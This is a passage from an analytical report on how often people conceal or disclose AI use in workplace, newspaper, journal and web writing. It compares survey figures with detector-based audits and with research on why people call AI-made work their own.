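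The risk of fake responses also depends on how Use.AI recruited people. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that AI is a greater threat when it can sign itself up than when researchers pick the participants in advance. If 10% of the July responses were fake, the share of real people who would not disclose AI use could be anywhere from 40%, if all the fake responses were counted as concealing AI use, to 51%, if none were. The range would be 43% to 49% at Prolific's 6%, and 8% to 78% at 41%.

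## What other surveys find about hiding and expecting disclosure

Little is known about how Use.AI found its respondents, so other surveys are a useful check on its results. Several pollsters have asked workers whether they hide their AI use, and several have asked the public who should disclose it. The figures for hiding range from 15% to about 60%, largely because the pollsters counted different things.

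### Hiding AI use at work

In the largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They drew respondents from research panels and matched them to national statistics on age, gender and region, with gaps in a few countries. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting firm KPMG partly funded the study.

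Two-thirds of the sample, 32,352 people, had jobs. The study calls them employees, though 16% were self-employed and 7% owned a business with staff. Those who used AI at work answered questions beginning "At your work, how often have you…", on a scale from "never" to "very often". Two items were about hiding AI use: "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "presented AI-generated content as your own".

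The study's best-known figure, 57%, is probably something like an average of two separate results. Melbourne Business School announced in *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* that 57% of employees hide their use of AI "and" present AI-generated work as their own. But about 61% had done one of these things and about 55% the other, so 57% is too high to be the share who did both and too low to be the share who did at least one.

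These figures all include people who answered "rarely". Without them, the 61% falls to 42% and the 55% to 39%. The percentages also appear to leave out the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. If so, roughly 45% of all employees had done the first at least once, and roughly 40% the second.

Neither item specifies how much of the work AI did, or whether anybody wanted to know. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI, so many of those who didn't disclose their use may not have broken any rule. Gillespie and colleagues suspect some under-reporting, even though the survey was anonymous.

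About two-thirds of students had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own, a higher share than among employees. The figure for Australian workers was 51%, according to HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*.

The study was the fourth in a series that began in 2020. No fifth appears to have followed, so the series' latest answers are nearly two years old. The share of employed US adults who use AI for work has since risen from 32% to 44%, according to Rutgers, so more workers now have AI use to disclose or hide.

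### A fall in "passing off"

A more recent American survey points to less hiding. WalkMe, whose software helps employees use workplace technology, has asked a similar question two years running. In 2026, 32.5% of 2,037 working adults admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% in 2025 (Lichtenberg, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, 2026).

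Part of the fall could come from a change in who answered. The 2025 poll covered 1,000 working adults "who use AI on the job", according to SAP (2025), the software company that owns WalkMe. The description of the 2026 sample doesn't mention AI use. If a third of that sample never used AI at work, the rate among users would not have changed (32.5% is two-thirds of 48.7%). But 90% of the 2026 respondents said they felt confident using AI, so probably far fewer than a third were non-users, and most of the fall is probably real.

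The change doesn't necessarily mean that workers have become more open. WalkMe (2026) attributes it to growing comfort with AI. Workers who are comfortable with AI might mention it to their colleagues more often. They might also now regard a chatbot's draft as their own, as 69% of Use.AI's respondents did if they had given the instructions and approved the result. Workers who think this way won't feel that they have passed anything off, however little they disclose.

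### Telling the boss

Surveys about telling a manager mostly give lower figures. In an Ipsos poll of more than 1,500 British workers, 33% said they did not discuss their use of AI with their bosses (Booth, *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey*, 2025). Only 13% of adults openly discussed it with senior staff. If both figures cover the same people, more than half are in neither group, presumably because many of them don't use AI at work. Among the rest, people were about two and a half times as likely not to discuss their use as to discuss it openly.

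Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* found that just 15% of more than 1,000 employed American adults had used AI for work without telling their manager. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) describes the same 15% as having used AI tools "privately", which suggests a more deliberate choice than never having discussed it. That could explain part of the difference from the British poll.

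A much higher figure has circulated from an April 2026 survey by a résumé-help website. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, reports that 60.7% of 1,000 full-time American employees had used AI to take over a coworker's tasks, and that 62.8% "never told their manager AI was doing the work".

The 62.8% is a share of the 607 people who had taken over such tasks, so it comes to about 38% of the sample. The sample included only workers worried about layoffs at their company, who may have had more reason than most to keep quiet.

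The 62.8% had chosen not to reveal *how much* of the work AI was doing, but many of them may have told their manager about it. Of the same 607 people, 38.7% had mentioned AI to their manager without saying how much it did. If these people are part of the 62.8%, as the wording suggests, only about 24% of the 607 had said nothing about AI at all. That is about 15% of the whole sample, the same as Resume Now's figure.

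Both ways of counting are defensible, because full disclosure includes saying how much of the work AI did. But a worker who tells her manager "I used ChatGPT for some of this" has not hidden her use of AI in the way Caldwell's account implies.

Caldwell also reports that concealment "climbed to 74.3%" at companies that had laid people off. But in the original survey, 74.3% is the share of workers at companies with many layoffs who had used AI to take over a coworker's tasks, whether or not they told anyone.

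### Publishing AI-made text

TechRadar's headline refers to publishing, which none of these workplace figures covers. A 2025 survey of 1,481 working writers, *A.I. and The Writing Profession*, comes closer. Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff.com commissioned it, and the author Josh Bernoff analysed the answers.

Publishers Weekly reported that 61% of the writers used AI tools. It put the share who used AI to generate text that they then edited at 63%, and the share who used it to generate text for publication at 7%. The 63% must be a share of the AI users, because only 61% of the writers used AI at all. The article elsewhere calls the 7% a share of respondents, but it is probably a share of the AI users too, which would mean that about 4% of all the writers used AI to generate text for publication.

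Fiction authors were warier of AI. Of the 291 surveyed, 42% used it at least sometimes, and 11% used it to create publishable text, though the article doesn't make clear whether the 11% is of all the fiction authors or only of those who used AI.

The 7% is close to the figure in YouGov's 2025 survey of the American public, in which 8% of those who wrote with AI had sent entire documents or messages unedited. Handing over unedited chatbot text seems rare among both professionals and amateurs.

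The share of writers who publish AI-made work is probably higher than 7%, because some of the 63% may have edited very little. Even if many of them did, publishing AI-made work is probably far less common than using AI in general, which includes search, brainstorming and looking for synonyms. The 7% also includes any writers who told their readers about the AI, so the share who published such text without disclosure could be below 7%.

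The article doesn't explain how the survey found its writers, and people who write for a living have more to lose from a bad reputation than someone sending a memo. So the survey is better evidence of the gap between using AI and publishing its output than of how often the general public does either.

### Who people think should disclose

Support for disclosure is strongest when institutions use AI to judge people. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026, at about the time Use.AI was releasing its own results. It found that 76% thought employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, 76% thought companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and 77% thought schools should disclose when AI evaluates students. The survey used an online non-probability sample with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region.

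Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of the three requirements, and nearly a fifth took no position. A similar group may have been undecided on Use.AI's question about other people.

In an April 2026 survey for the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, an even larger majority of workers, 94%, said they should know when AI is monitoring their work, according to Caldwell. This is understandable, because a job applicant rejected by an AI system may lose an income and has little chance of finding out how the employer made the decision, while someone reading a colleague's AI-written report can at least judge the report.

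The majority favoring disclosure is smaller for brands. Talker News' *Why nearly 3 in 5 agree brands must disclose AI use* (2026) presents an October poll by Talker Research in which 66% of people were comfortable using AI in their personal and professional lives. Being comfortable using AI is compatible with wanting brands to disclose it, and if the same people answered both questions, about a quarter or more must hold both views.

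The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country in June and July 2025, using quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning. The institute's June 2026 chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), is about people who get their news from chatbots, so the 2025 report is more useful here.

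In a survey of six countries, 77% of respondents used news daily, but only 19% saw AI labels on it daily. Few seemed to think that news organisations were hiding much, since only about 15% often or always suspected that an unlabelled story had involved AI. The figure was 30% in Argentina, 17% in the United States and around 10% in the other four countries.

People in the Reuters Institute survey were also much more comfortable with AI-assisted news than with AI-made news. 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. The figure rose to 43% for news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and to 62% for news made entirely by a human. Comfort also varied by task, from 55% for correcting spelling and grammar to 19% for artificial presenters and authors. A single question about whether others should disclose "AI use"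 would combine all these cases.

Many people may not have a firm view. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, describes a Pew Research Center survey about how people would feel if they learned that AI was involved in making works such as a speech, song, painting or news article. In all seven scenarios, more people reacted negatively than positively, but many gave no opinion in either direction.

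### Whose conduct the questions concern

The table lists the main results. The questions about what respondents do are mostly about their own jobs, while those about what others should do are mostly about institutions.

| Survey | Sample and method | Whose conduct | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use.AI | 7,200 adults in four regions; method unknown | Their own | Would not reveal AI's part in work under their own name | 46% |
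| Gillespie and colleagues | 32,352 people with jobs in 47 countries; panels matched on age, gender and region | Their own, at work | Had avoided revealing AI use; had presented AI content as their own | About 61% for one and 55% for the other, among AI users |
| WalkMe | 2,037 working American adults; the pollster Propeller Insights ran the survey | Their own, at work | Had passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
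| Ipsos, in Booth | More than 1,500 British workers aged 16 to 75 | Their own, at work | Do not discuss their AI use with their bosses | 33% |
| Resume Now | More than 1,000 employed American adults | Their own, at work | Had used AI for work without telling their manager | 15% |
| Writers' survey, in Publishers Weekly | 1,481 working writers | Their own, in writing | Use AI to generate text for publication | 7%, probably of AI users |
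| Use.AI | The same 7,200 adults, as far as is known | Other people's | Others should disclose AI use for equivalent tasks | 54% |
| Rutgers | 5,154 American adults; online quota sample | Employers, companies and schools | Should disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them | 76% to 77% |
| Talker News | Poll by Talker Research | Brands | Must disclose AI use | Nearly three in five |
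| Reuters Institute | About 2,000 people in each of six countries; online quota samples | News organisations | See AI labels on news daily | 19% |

The Melbourne study found that 57% of AI-using workers in 47 countries hide their AI use, and Rutgers found that 76% of American adults demand disclosure. Because these figures describe different groups, they can't be combined to show how many people hide their own AI use while demanding disclosure from others. If both figures described the same people, the overlap would be at least 33% (57 + 76 − 100).

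Even if the same respondents hid their own AI use and expected others to disclose theirs, they wouldn't necessarily have a double standard. A nurse might use a chatbot to tidy her handover notes without mentioning it, but think her hospital should tell job applicants if AI screens their applications. Her rule might be that people should disclose AI when it makes decisions about someone's livelihood. Under that rule, she would be exempting herself only if she screened applicants with AI without telling them.

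The two kinds of conduct are still connected in practice, because institutions act through their employees. A brand can't tell its customers that AI wrote an advertisement if the copywriter has hidden this from the brand. Someone who wants brands to disclose AI use but hides her own AI use from her marketing manager would undermine the rule she supports. None of these surveys shows how many such people there are.

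Gillespie and colleagues did ask about other people in the same setting as the respondents. Among employees, 63% had seen or heard of others using AI tools inappropriately at work, while 47% said they had used AI in ways that "could be considered inappropriate". The gap was wider among students, at 84% and 56%. Several people can know about the same person's misuse, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that people overlook faults in themselves that they notice in others. If one worker in ten misused AI and everyone knew the habits of ten colleagues chosen at random, about 65% of workers would know of at least one case (1 − 0.9^10). The question was also about what respondents had seen or heard of, not what they thought others should do.

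### Where 46% falls

Use.AI's 54% is well below the Rutgers figures but not far from the result for brands. It doesn't look suspiciously low, because the Rutgers questions were about AI that judges people, and support for disclosure would probably be lower for other individuals' ordinary work.

If Use.AI asked about work in which AI merely played a role, its 46% for hiding is ordinary. It is higher than the British 33% and much higher than Resume Now's 15%, but lower than the Melbourne study's figures for workers who use AI. It is closest to the 40% and 45% that the Melbourne study implies for all workers.

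These surveys mostly asked what people had already done, while Use.AI asked what they would do. Someone who once kept quiet about using AI counts in the Melbourne figures even if she has disclosed it ever since.

If Use.AI asked about work created mainly by AI, its 46% looks high. In a WalkMe survey, 32.5% of American workers said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own, and that survey left out retired people and others without jobs, who have fewer occasions to do so. The writers' 7% is lower still, but it excludes AI drafts that the writers edited, even lightly.

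## How often AI use is disclosed in published work

Checking published articles for a note about AI is a more direct way to measure disclosure than surveys, which rely on what people say about themselves. But articles without a note include both those written without AI and those whose writers used it and didn't disclose it. To count undisclosed use, researchers first have to work out which texts AI wrote.

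### How researchers count undisclosed AI text

Researchers run a large set of texts through a detector, a program trained on human and AI writing to recognise differences in word choice and sentence structure. They estimate how often the detector is wrong, for example by testing it on texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people still wrote almost everything themselves. Then they read a sample of the flagged texts to see whether they mention AI.

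A detector's detection rate, d, is the share of AI texts it catches, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of human-written texts it flags by mistake. If a fraction p of the texts are AI-made, the detector will flag a fraction pd + (1 − p)f of all the texts. When p is small, there can be as many mistaken flags as correct ones, even if f is only 1%.

In an invented example, AI wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and a detector catches 90% of the AI articles but also flags 1% of the human ones. It therefore flags 90 AI articles and 99 human ones. If half of the people who used AI disclosed it, researchers would find 45 disclosures among the 189 flagged articles and conclude that 76% of AI use is hidden, when the true figure is 50%. The estimate is too high because it counts the 99 human articles as undisclosed AI use.

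The problem shrinks as AI text becomes more common, because the same detector then makes fewer mistakes for each AI article it finds.

| AI articles among 10,000 | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Disclosures found | Apparent non-disclosure (true figure 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 45 | 76% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 225 | 59% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 900 | 52% |

A detector with a lower false positive rate also helps. At a rate of 0.1%, the first row would contain only about ten human articles, and apparent non-disclosure would be 55%.

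Missing some AI text does less harm, as long as the detector misses open and secretive users equally often. But it may miss secretive users more often, because people who want to hide their AI use have a reason to rewrite the passages that sound most like a chatbot. The study would then underestimate hidden use.

### American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They presented the study at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages appeared to be written by AI and others by a person. Together, the two groups made up about 9% of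 the articles, or about 17,000.

The researchers then read 100 of the articles flagged as "AI-generated", each from a different newspaper, and found that five disclosed the use of AI. This result applies to AI-made articles rather than AI-assisted ones. If the 100 were a random sample of AI-made articles, the overall disclosure rate for such articles would probably be between about 2% and 11%.

False positives can't explain much of this. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.001% on news, which would mean about two mistakes in the whole collection. That figure comes from the company, and two of the study's authors created the detector. Russell and colleagues also ran 500 of the articles Pangram had called AI-generated through a rival detector, GPTZero, which agreed on about 78% of them. They think most of the disagreement arose because the two programs treat mixed text differently.

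If GPTZero was right every time it disagreed with the other detector, and the audited articles were typical, humans wrote about 22 of the 100. Five disclosures among the other 78 is still only 6%. Even if humans wrote half of the audited articles, 90% of the rest would have no disclosure.

All five disclosures came from the seven newspapers whose public policies allow AI if journalists tell readers about it. Another 91 had no public policy, and two banned AI. Seven newspapers are too few to show that such policies lead to disclosure. The disclosures were also all on routine environmental reports, such as weather forecasts and air quality alerts, where reporters probably have little to lose by admitting they used AI. Oregon Live, for example, adds a note to its forecasts that generative AI drafted them from National Weather Service information.

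Such notes would be useful to readers elsewhere because, according to the ACL version of the study, AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain invented claims.

Opinion articles are closer to what Use.AI asked about, because the author's name is a large part of why people read them. In the summer of 2025, the detector Pangram flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, but only 0.7% of the same papers' news articles. Guest writers such as politicians and executives accounted for most of the flagged pieces, while veteran columnists rarely used AI. Russell and colleagues describe this AI use as almost completely undisclosed. But nearly nine in ten of the flagged pieces were classified as mixed human and AI writing, and a detector can't show whether a chatbot polished the writer's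 draft or wrote the piece from an outline.

The researchers also followed ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, who had at least three flagged articles. The share of their work that Pangram flagged rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, and none of the ten disclosed any AI use to readers. These reporters don't represent reporters in general, because the researchers picked them for their flagged articles. But Pangram labelled their older articles as human-written, so it probably wasn't reacting to their personal styles.

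Writers sometimes don't know that their articles contain AI text. Pangram classified a *Calexico Chronicle* story as human-written except for a quotation, which the reporter had probably received as a prepared statement. Nobody could expect the reporter to disclose AI use by whoever prepared it.

### Journal articles

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading scholarly journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. But of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025.

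These percentages are shares of all papers, including those whose authors never used AI. A disclosure rate of 0.43% would be excellent if only 0.5% of authors had used AI. He and Bu needed an estimate of how much AI writing the journals contained to find the disclosure rate among users.

They estimated the share written by AI for whole groups of papers at once, using the adjectives in the abstracts. As an invented example, suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI ones. If 3% of this year's abstracts contain it, AI probably wrote about 20% of the year's abstracts, because 80% × 1% + 20% × 11% = 3%. The actual method uses all the adjectives and finds the mixture of human and AI writing that makes their observed frequencies most likely. It can't identify any particular paper as AI-written.

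For the first quarter of 2025, this estimate was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed signs of AI use. He and Bu conclude that only one in 40 of these papers disclosed it, which would mean that about 97% or 98% of AI users did not.

A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) objected that the suspected authors may not have used AI. The researchers He and Bu accept that their method could mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI writing. They repeated the analysis in three other ways and got similar trends. Two of these also relied on word frequencies, so they could share the same weaknesses. The third used a separate online detector, ZeroGPT, but on only 30 abstracts a month, and its results matched less closely.

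The 17% estimate would have to be more than 20 times too high to change the conclusion, though. Non-disclosure among users would be as low as 46% only if about 0.8% of papers involved AI (0.43 ÷ 0.54).

He and Bu may also have missed some disclosures. They used keywords to find passages that might be about AI, then used a language model to pick out those that described help with writing. They report that the 76 disclosures were in the methods or acknowledgements, but many journals ask for a statement just before the references. A few collect it only through the submission system or a cover letter, so it wouldn't appear in the published paper. Even if the search found only one disclosure in ten, about three-quarters of AI use would still be undisclosed.

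A more serious difficulty is deciding which uses needed disclosure. The word counts can't distinguish an author who asked a chatbot to correct her English from one who had it write the paper, and some publishers exempt minor editing, so some of the 97% must have followed the rules. Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, told *The Scientist* that such exemptions have no clear boundary and that publishers should drop them. *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford's article in that magazine, reports that Glynn considered the study's approach better than some but questioned how it sorted the different uses of AI, because they overlap so much. Glynn also agreed with He and Bu that real use is probably higher than their estimate.

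Journals' AI policies made little visible difference. AI writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Two-thirds of the papers with disclosures came from journals with a policy, which is close to those journals' share of the total. He and Bu warn that some policies may have been too new to affect papers already on their way to publication.

The American Association for Cancer Research was able to compare flagged text with authors' declarations because it ran Pangram on manuscripts submitted to its journals, which required authors to disclose AI use. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) describes the design, which covered submissions to ten journals from 2021 to 2024. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that 23% of the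 abstracts submitted in 2024 probably contained AI text and that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use. If the second figure refers to authors of flagged manuscripts, more than three-quarters of them disclosed nothing, despite the requirement.

### Web pages

Researchers have measured AI writing across the web as a whole, but not how often it is disclosed. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web made between January 2021 and July 2026. An open version of Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met that threshold.

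The detector flagged some of those pages by mistake. It flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, almost none of which AI could have written. The true figure for July is therefore probably closer to 9%, not counting AI text that the detector missed.

The effect is much larger where AI writing is rare. On university and college (.edu) sites, the detector flagged about 0.5% of pages before ChatGPT and 1% in early 2026, so roughly half of the pages it now flags there could be human-written. On .com sites, where the share rose from 1.1% to 9.4%, the figure is about a tenth. Counting every flagged .edu page without a disclosure as hidden AI use would be the mistake described in the first row of the table above.

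Agreement between detectors can also look stronger than it is. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's more accurate commercial model as well, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. But when most pages are human-written, two detectors will agree most of the time even if they flag pages at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.61, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both models flagged the same number of pages, nearly two-thirds of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. The totals are more reliable than the result for any single page.

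The 10% figure includes pages published before ChatGPT's release, which lower it. Among pages dated after the release, 35% showed signs of AI. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and these may not be typical of the rest.

These figures don't measure disclosure, because the researchers did not check whether the flagged pages mentioned AI. A page with a clear notice at the top could still count towards the 10%. Many pages also have no named author, such as shops' product descriptions, so nobody is claiming the work as their own. If the detector is about right, roughly one page in ten at most contains substantial undisclosed AI writing. Checking for disclosure would be fairly easy, since the July sample contains only about a thousand flagged pages and a few people could read them all.

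### Researchers' own accounts

Researchers report disclosing AI use far more often than He and Bu found in published papers. In September 2026, Oxford University Press released a survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide. Nearly half of the journal authors surveyed did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026).

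That is close to Use.AI's 46%, but it includes a different group of people. An author who declared a chatbot's help with her English but not with her literature review has failed to acknowledge the full extent of her use. She might still have told Use.AI that she would disclose, because she did disclose some of it.

Many authors also weren't asked whether they had used AI. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that, of 1,119 respondents who had published a journal article in the previous year, 42% said the journal had asked them, 40% said it had not and 18% weren't sure. The share who were not asked was higher for books (52%) and grant applications (61%). Some of the people who disclosed too little may have done so because nobody asked.

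In Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026), 74% of respondents were unclear about what they should disclose, and only 36% kept records of their AI use during research. Without records, even an author who wants to disclose AI use may struggle to give an accurate account months later. One respondent said, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why authors aren't disclosing AI use* (2026) points out that some authors may not realise they have used AI at all, because software companies have built it into email, search and word processing.

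A small survey of digital humanities scholars, who use computing to study subjects such as literature and history, comes closer to the joint result that Use.AI never published. Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025), in *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research*, analysed 99 complete responses collected between February and May 2025. Sixty-three respondents thought it necessary to disclose AI use in research, but only 28 of those 63 had ever done so, 20 of them just once or twice.

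Thirty-five people, or about 35% of the sample, said that disclosure was necessary but had never disclosed anything. Some of them may never have used AI in their research and so had nothing to disclose, which makes 35% the upper limit on the share who broke their own rule by never disclosing. Some of the 28 may also have broken it on other occasions. The respondents came through social media and mailing lists, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer.

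### A higher rate in mathematics

Disclosure is now much more common in at least one field. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 new preprints posted in two areas of mathematics during one week in September 2026. Of these, 61 (40%) declared some use of AI, including 53 in which AI had helped with the mathematics itself. Another six stated that no AI had been used, and 85 had no statement about AI.

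No detector was used, so the amount of hidden use is unknown. Non-disclosure among AI users could range from zero, if none of the 85 papers that had no statement about AI had used it, to 58% (85 out of 146), if all of them had. It would be 46% if 52 of the 85 had. De Bie thinks the declared figures probably understate real use, but even 58% is far below the 97% implied by He and Bu's study.

The difference between 0.43% and 40% of papers is probably too large for the 18 months between the studies to explain alone. He and Bu looked only for disclosures of help with writing, whereas most of the mathematicians disclosed help with their results. An author might think a chatbot's grammar corrections too trivial to mention but feel obliged to say that it proved a lemma. De Bie also read the papers by hand and so was less likely to miss a disclosure in an unusual place.

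De Bie then wrote to the researchers behind all 152 papers, asking those without a statement to add one. De Bie received 33 replies, and several researchers promised to include a statement in their next revision, so their omission seems to have been an oversight.

### Above or below 46%

The studies that checked the texts themselves found non-disclosure rates well above Use.AI's 46%. The lower figures come mostly from researchers' reports of their own conduct, and from mathematics, where the true rate could be above or below 46%.

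| Evidence | Share not disclosing | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Use.AI | 46% | All respondents, whether or not they use AI |
| Russell and colleagues | 95% | Newspaper articles flagged as AI-generated |
| He and Bu | About 97% | Estimated papers with AI writing, early 2025 |
| American Association for Cancer Research, in Price | More than 75% | Probably authors of flagged manuscripts |
| Oxford University Press, in Times Higher Education | Nearly half, in full | Journal authors |
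| Ma and colleagues | 56% | Scholars who thought disclosure necessary |
| De Bie | 0% to 58% | Mathematics papers that used AI |

The newspaper audit is the best match for TechRadar's headline about publishing work "created mainly by AI". Its figure is about twice as high, but this doesn't show that Use.AI's respondents understated how secretive they would be.

Use.AI surveyed people, but the audits counted texts, most of which can come from a few prolific people. Suppose 100 people write with AI, and the 54 who disclose it publish one article each while the 46 who don't publish 20 each. Then 94% of the articles (920 of 974) would have no disclosure, even though most of the people disclose their AI use. Something like this could happen at newspapers. Russell and colleagues traced AI text to 1,453 writers, or about 12 flagged articles each if every article had a named author. They also followed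 ten reporters, and Pangram flagged 90% of the most prolific one's 2025 articles.

A reporter may also have told her editor that she used AI, but the newspaper published the story without a note. A survey would count her as having disclosed her AI use, while an audit would count her article as undisclosed. This mismatch doesn't arise when an employee sends a report to her manager, because she decides what to tell the manager.

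Use.AI also asked about private emails and school reports, which these studies can't cover, and about what people would do rather than what they had done. A closer comparison would follow a random sample of people for a few months, with their consent, and check what they sent under their own names against a log of their AI use. They would probably disclose more than usual because they knew they were being watched, so the result would underestimate how much AI use they normally leave undisclosed.

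## Why people call AI-made work their own

Someone who signs a chatbot's report without mentioning the chatbot may regard the report as her own and so not think she is hiding anything. Most of Use.AI's respondents accepted at least one reason for regarding such work as one's own: instructing the AI and approving the result, revising its draft, or taking responsibility for its accuracy. But people can mean several things by calling work their own.

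Someone who uses AI to make a report may feel that it is hers. Psychologists call this psychological ownership, and *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes that people feel the same way about social media profiles and virtual goods in games, regardless of who legally owns them. She may name herself as the author. She may own the copyright, which lets her stop others from copying the text. She may also be answerable for the report and have to explain any wrong figures in it.

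Even without AI, the person who writes something, the person who owns it and the person responsible for it are often different people. An employee who writes a report usually feels that it is hers and puts her name on it, but her employer normally owns the copyright. A politician may deliver a speech that an aide wrote and still be responsible for what it says. So when 69% of respondents say that AI-generated work belongs to them if they gave the instructions and approved the result, it isn't clear whether they are claiming authorship, legal ownership, responsibility or some combination of these.

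### Signing without feeling like the owner

Draxler, Werner and colleagues tested in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) whether people who sign AI text also feel that it belongs to them. In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, 30 people recruited online each uploaded four postcards about an imaginary trip to New York to a blog-style website. They wrote one themselves, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one AI postcard, picked another from a set of three, and had to accept the third as it was. The upload form had an empty box for the author's name.

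Participants then marked on a scale from "me" to "AI" who each text should belong to. In most cases they thought the AI postcards should belong to the AI. Yet for each AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI in the author box, and most of the others entered their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Training GPT-3 on a participant's own writing did not clearly change their sense of ownership.

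The participants gave very different reasons for not wanting compulsory labels. One said AI "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", which implies that there is nothing to disclose. Another expected that people "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered", which implies that a label would tell readers something they would mind.

In December 2022 the researchers ran a second study, in which 96 people each received two postcards. The researchers told them that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, but GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author from a list that included the ghostwriter. Seventy-one (74%) credited the AI and 79 (82%) credited Sasha.

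The share who credited the AI rose from at most 23% to 74%. Other parts of the design also changed, but the list is the most likely reason for the rise, because it showed participants that they could name the AI. Many people in the first study may never have considered doing so.

Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit AI less often than human ghostwriters, and report a highly significant difference. But their test statistic doesn't fit their counts. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. If b people credited only the human and c credited only the AI, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). Here b − c is 8, so the statistic can't be larger than 8, but the paper gives 31.92. If more than 16 people credited only one ghostwriter, the difference could be chance.

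The first study partly supports Use.AI's 69%. When participants could only accept the postcard text, without even writing a prompt, 23 of the 30 (77%) still left AI out of the author box. But most of them also thought the text should belong to the AI. If Use.AI asked whether people feel the work is their own, that result is evidence against its figure. Also, nobody received these postcards, and participants might have been more careful about the author's name, or less honest, if a real friend were going to read them.

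### Giving instructions and approving the result

A prompt can be three words long or contain most of the ideas in the finished text, and this affects how much people feel the text is theirs. In an experiment by Joshi and Vogel, people wrote prompts of 3 to 150 words for AI-generated short stories, and those who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories. Their later paper, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), tested interfaces that made short prompts tiresome to submit. Users had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, unless they wrote more. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership than with an ordinary button, but everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the change.

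In a second experiment, Joshi and Vogel added AI-generated suggestions for expanding the prompt. Prompts became even longer, but users didn't feel more ownership. Longer prompts may increase the feeling of ownership only if users have to think of the extra words themselves.

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse what users contributed in 638 real conversations where they worked with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing or planning. Users did 75% to 89% of the goal-setting, and the AI did 96% to 99% of the work of carrying out the goals. These shares fit the idea that the person directs and the machine produces, but the AI's share of the goal-setting grew as the goals became more specific. For example, a user might ask for a plan for a day out in Manhattan, and the chatbot might add the more specific goal of including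 a rest after lunch.

Vague instructions leave more of these decisions to the AI. In simulations where a language model played the user, the assistant introduced 31% of the specific requirements under normal conditions and 70% when the simulated user was vague.

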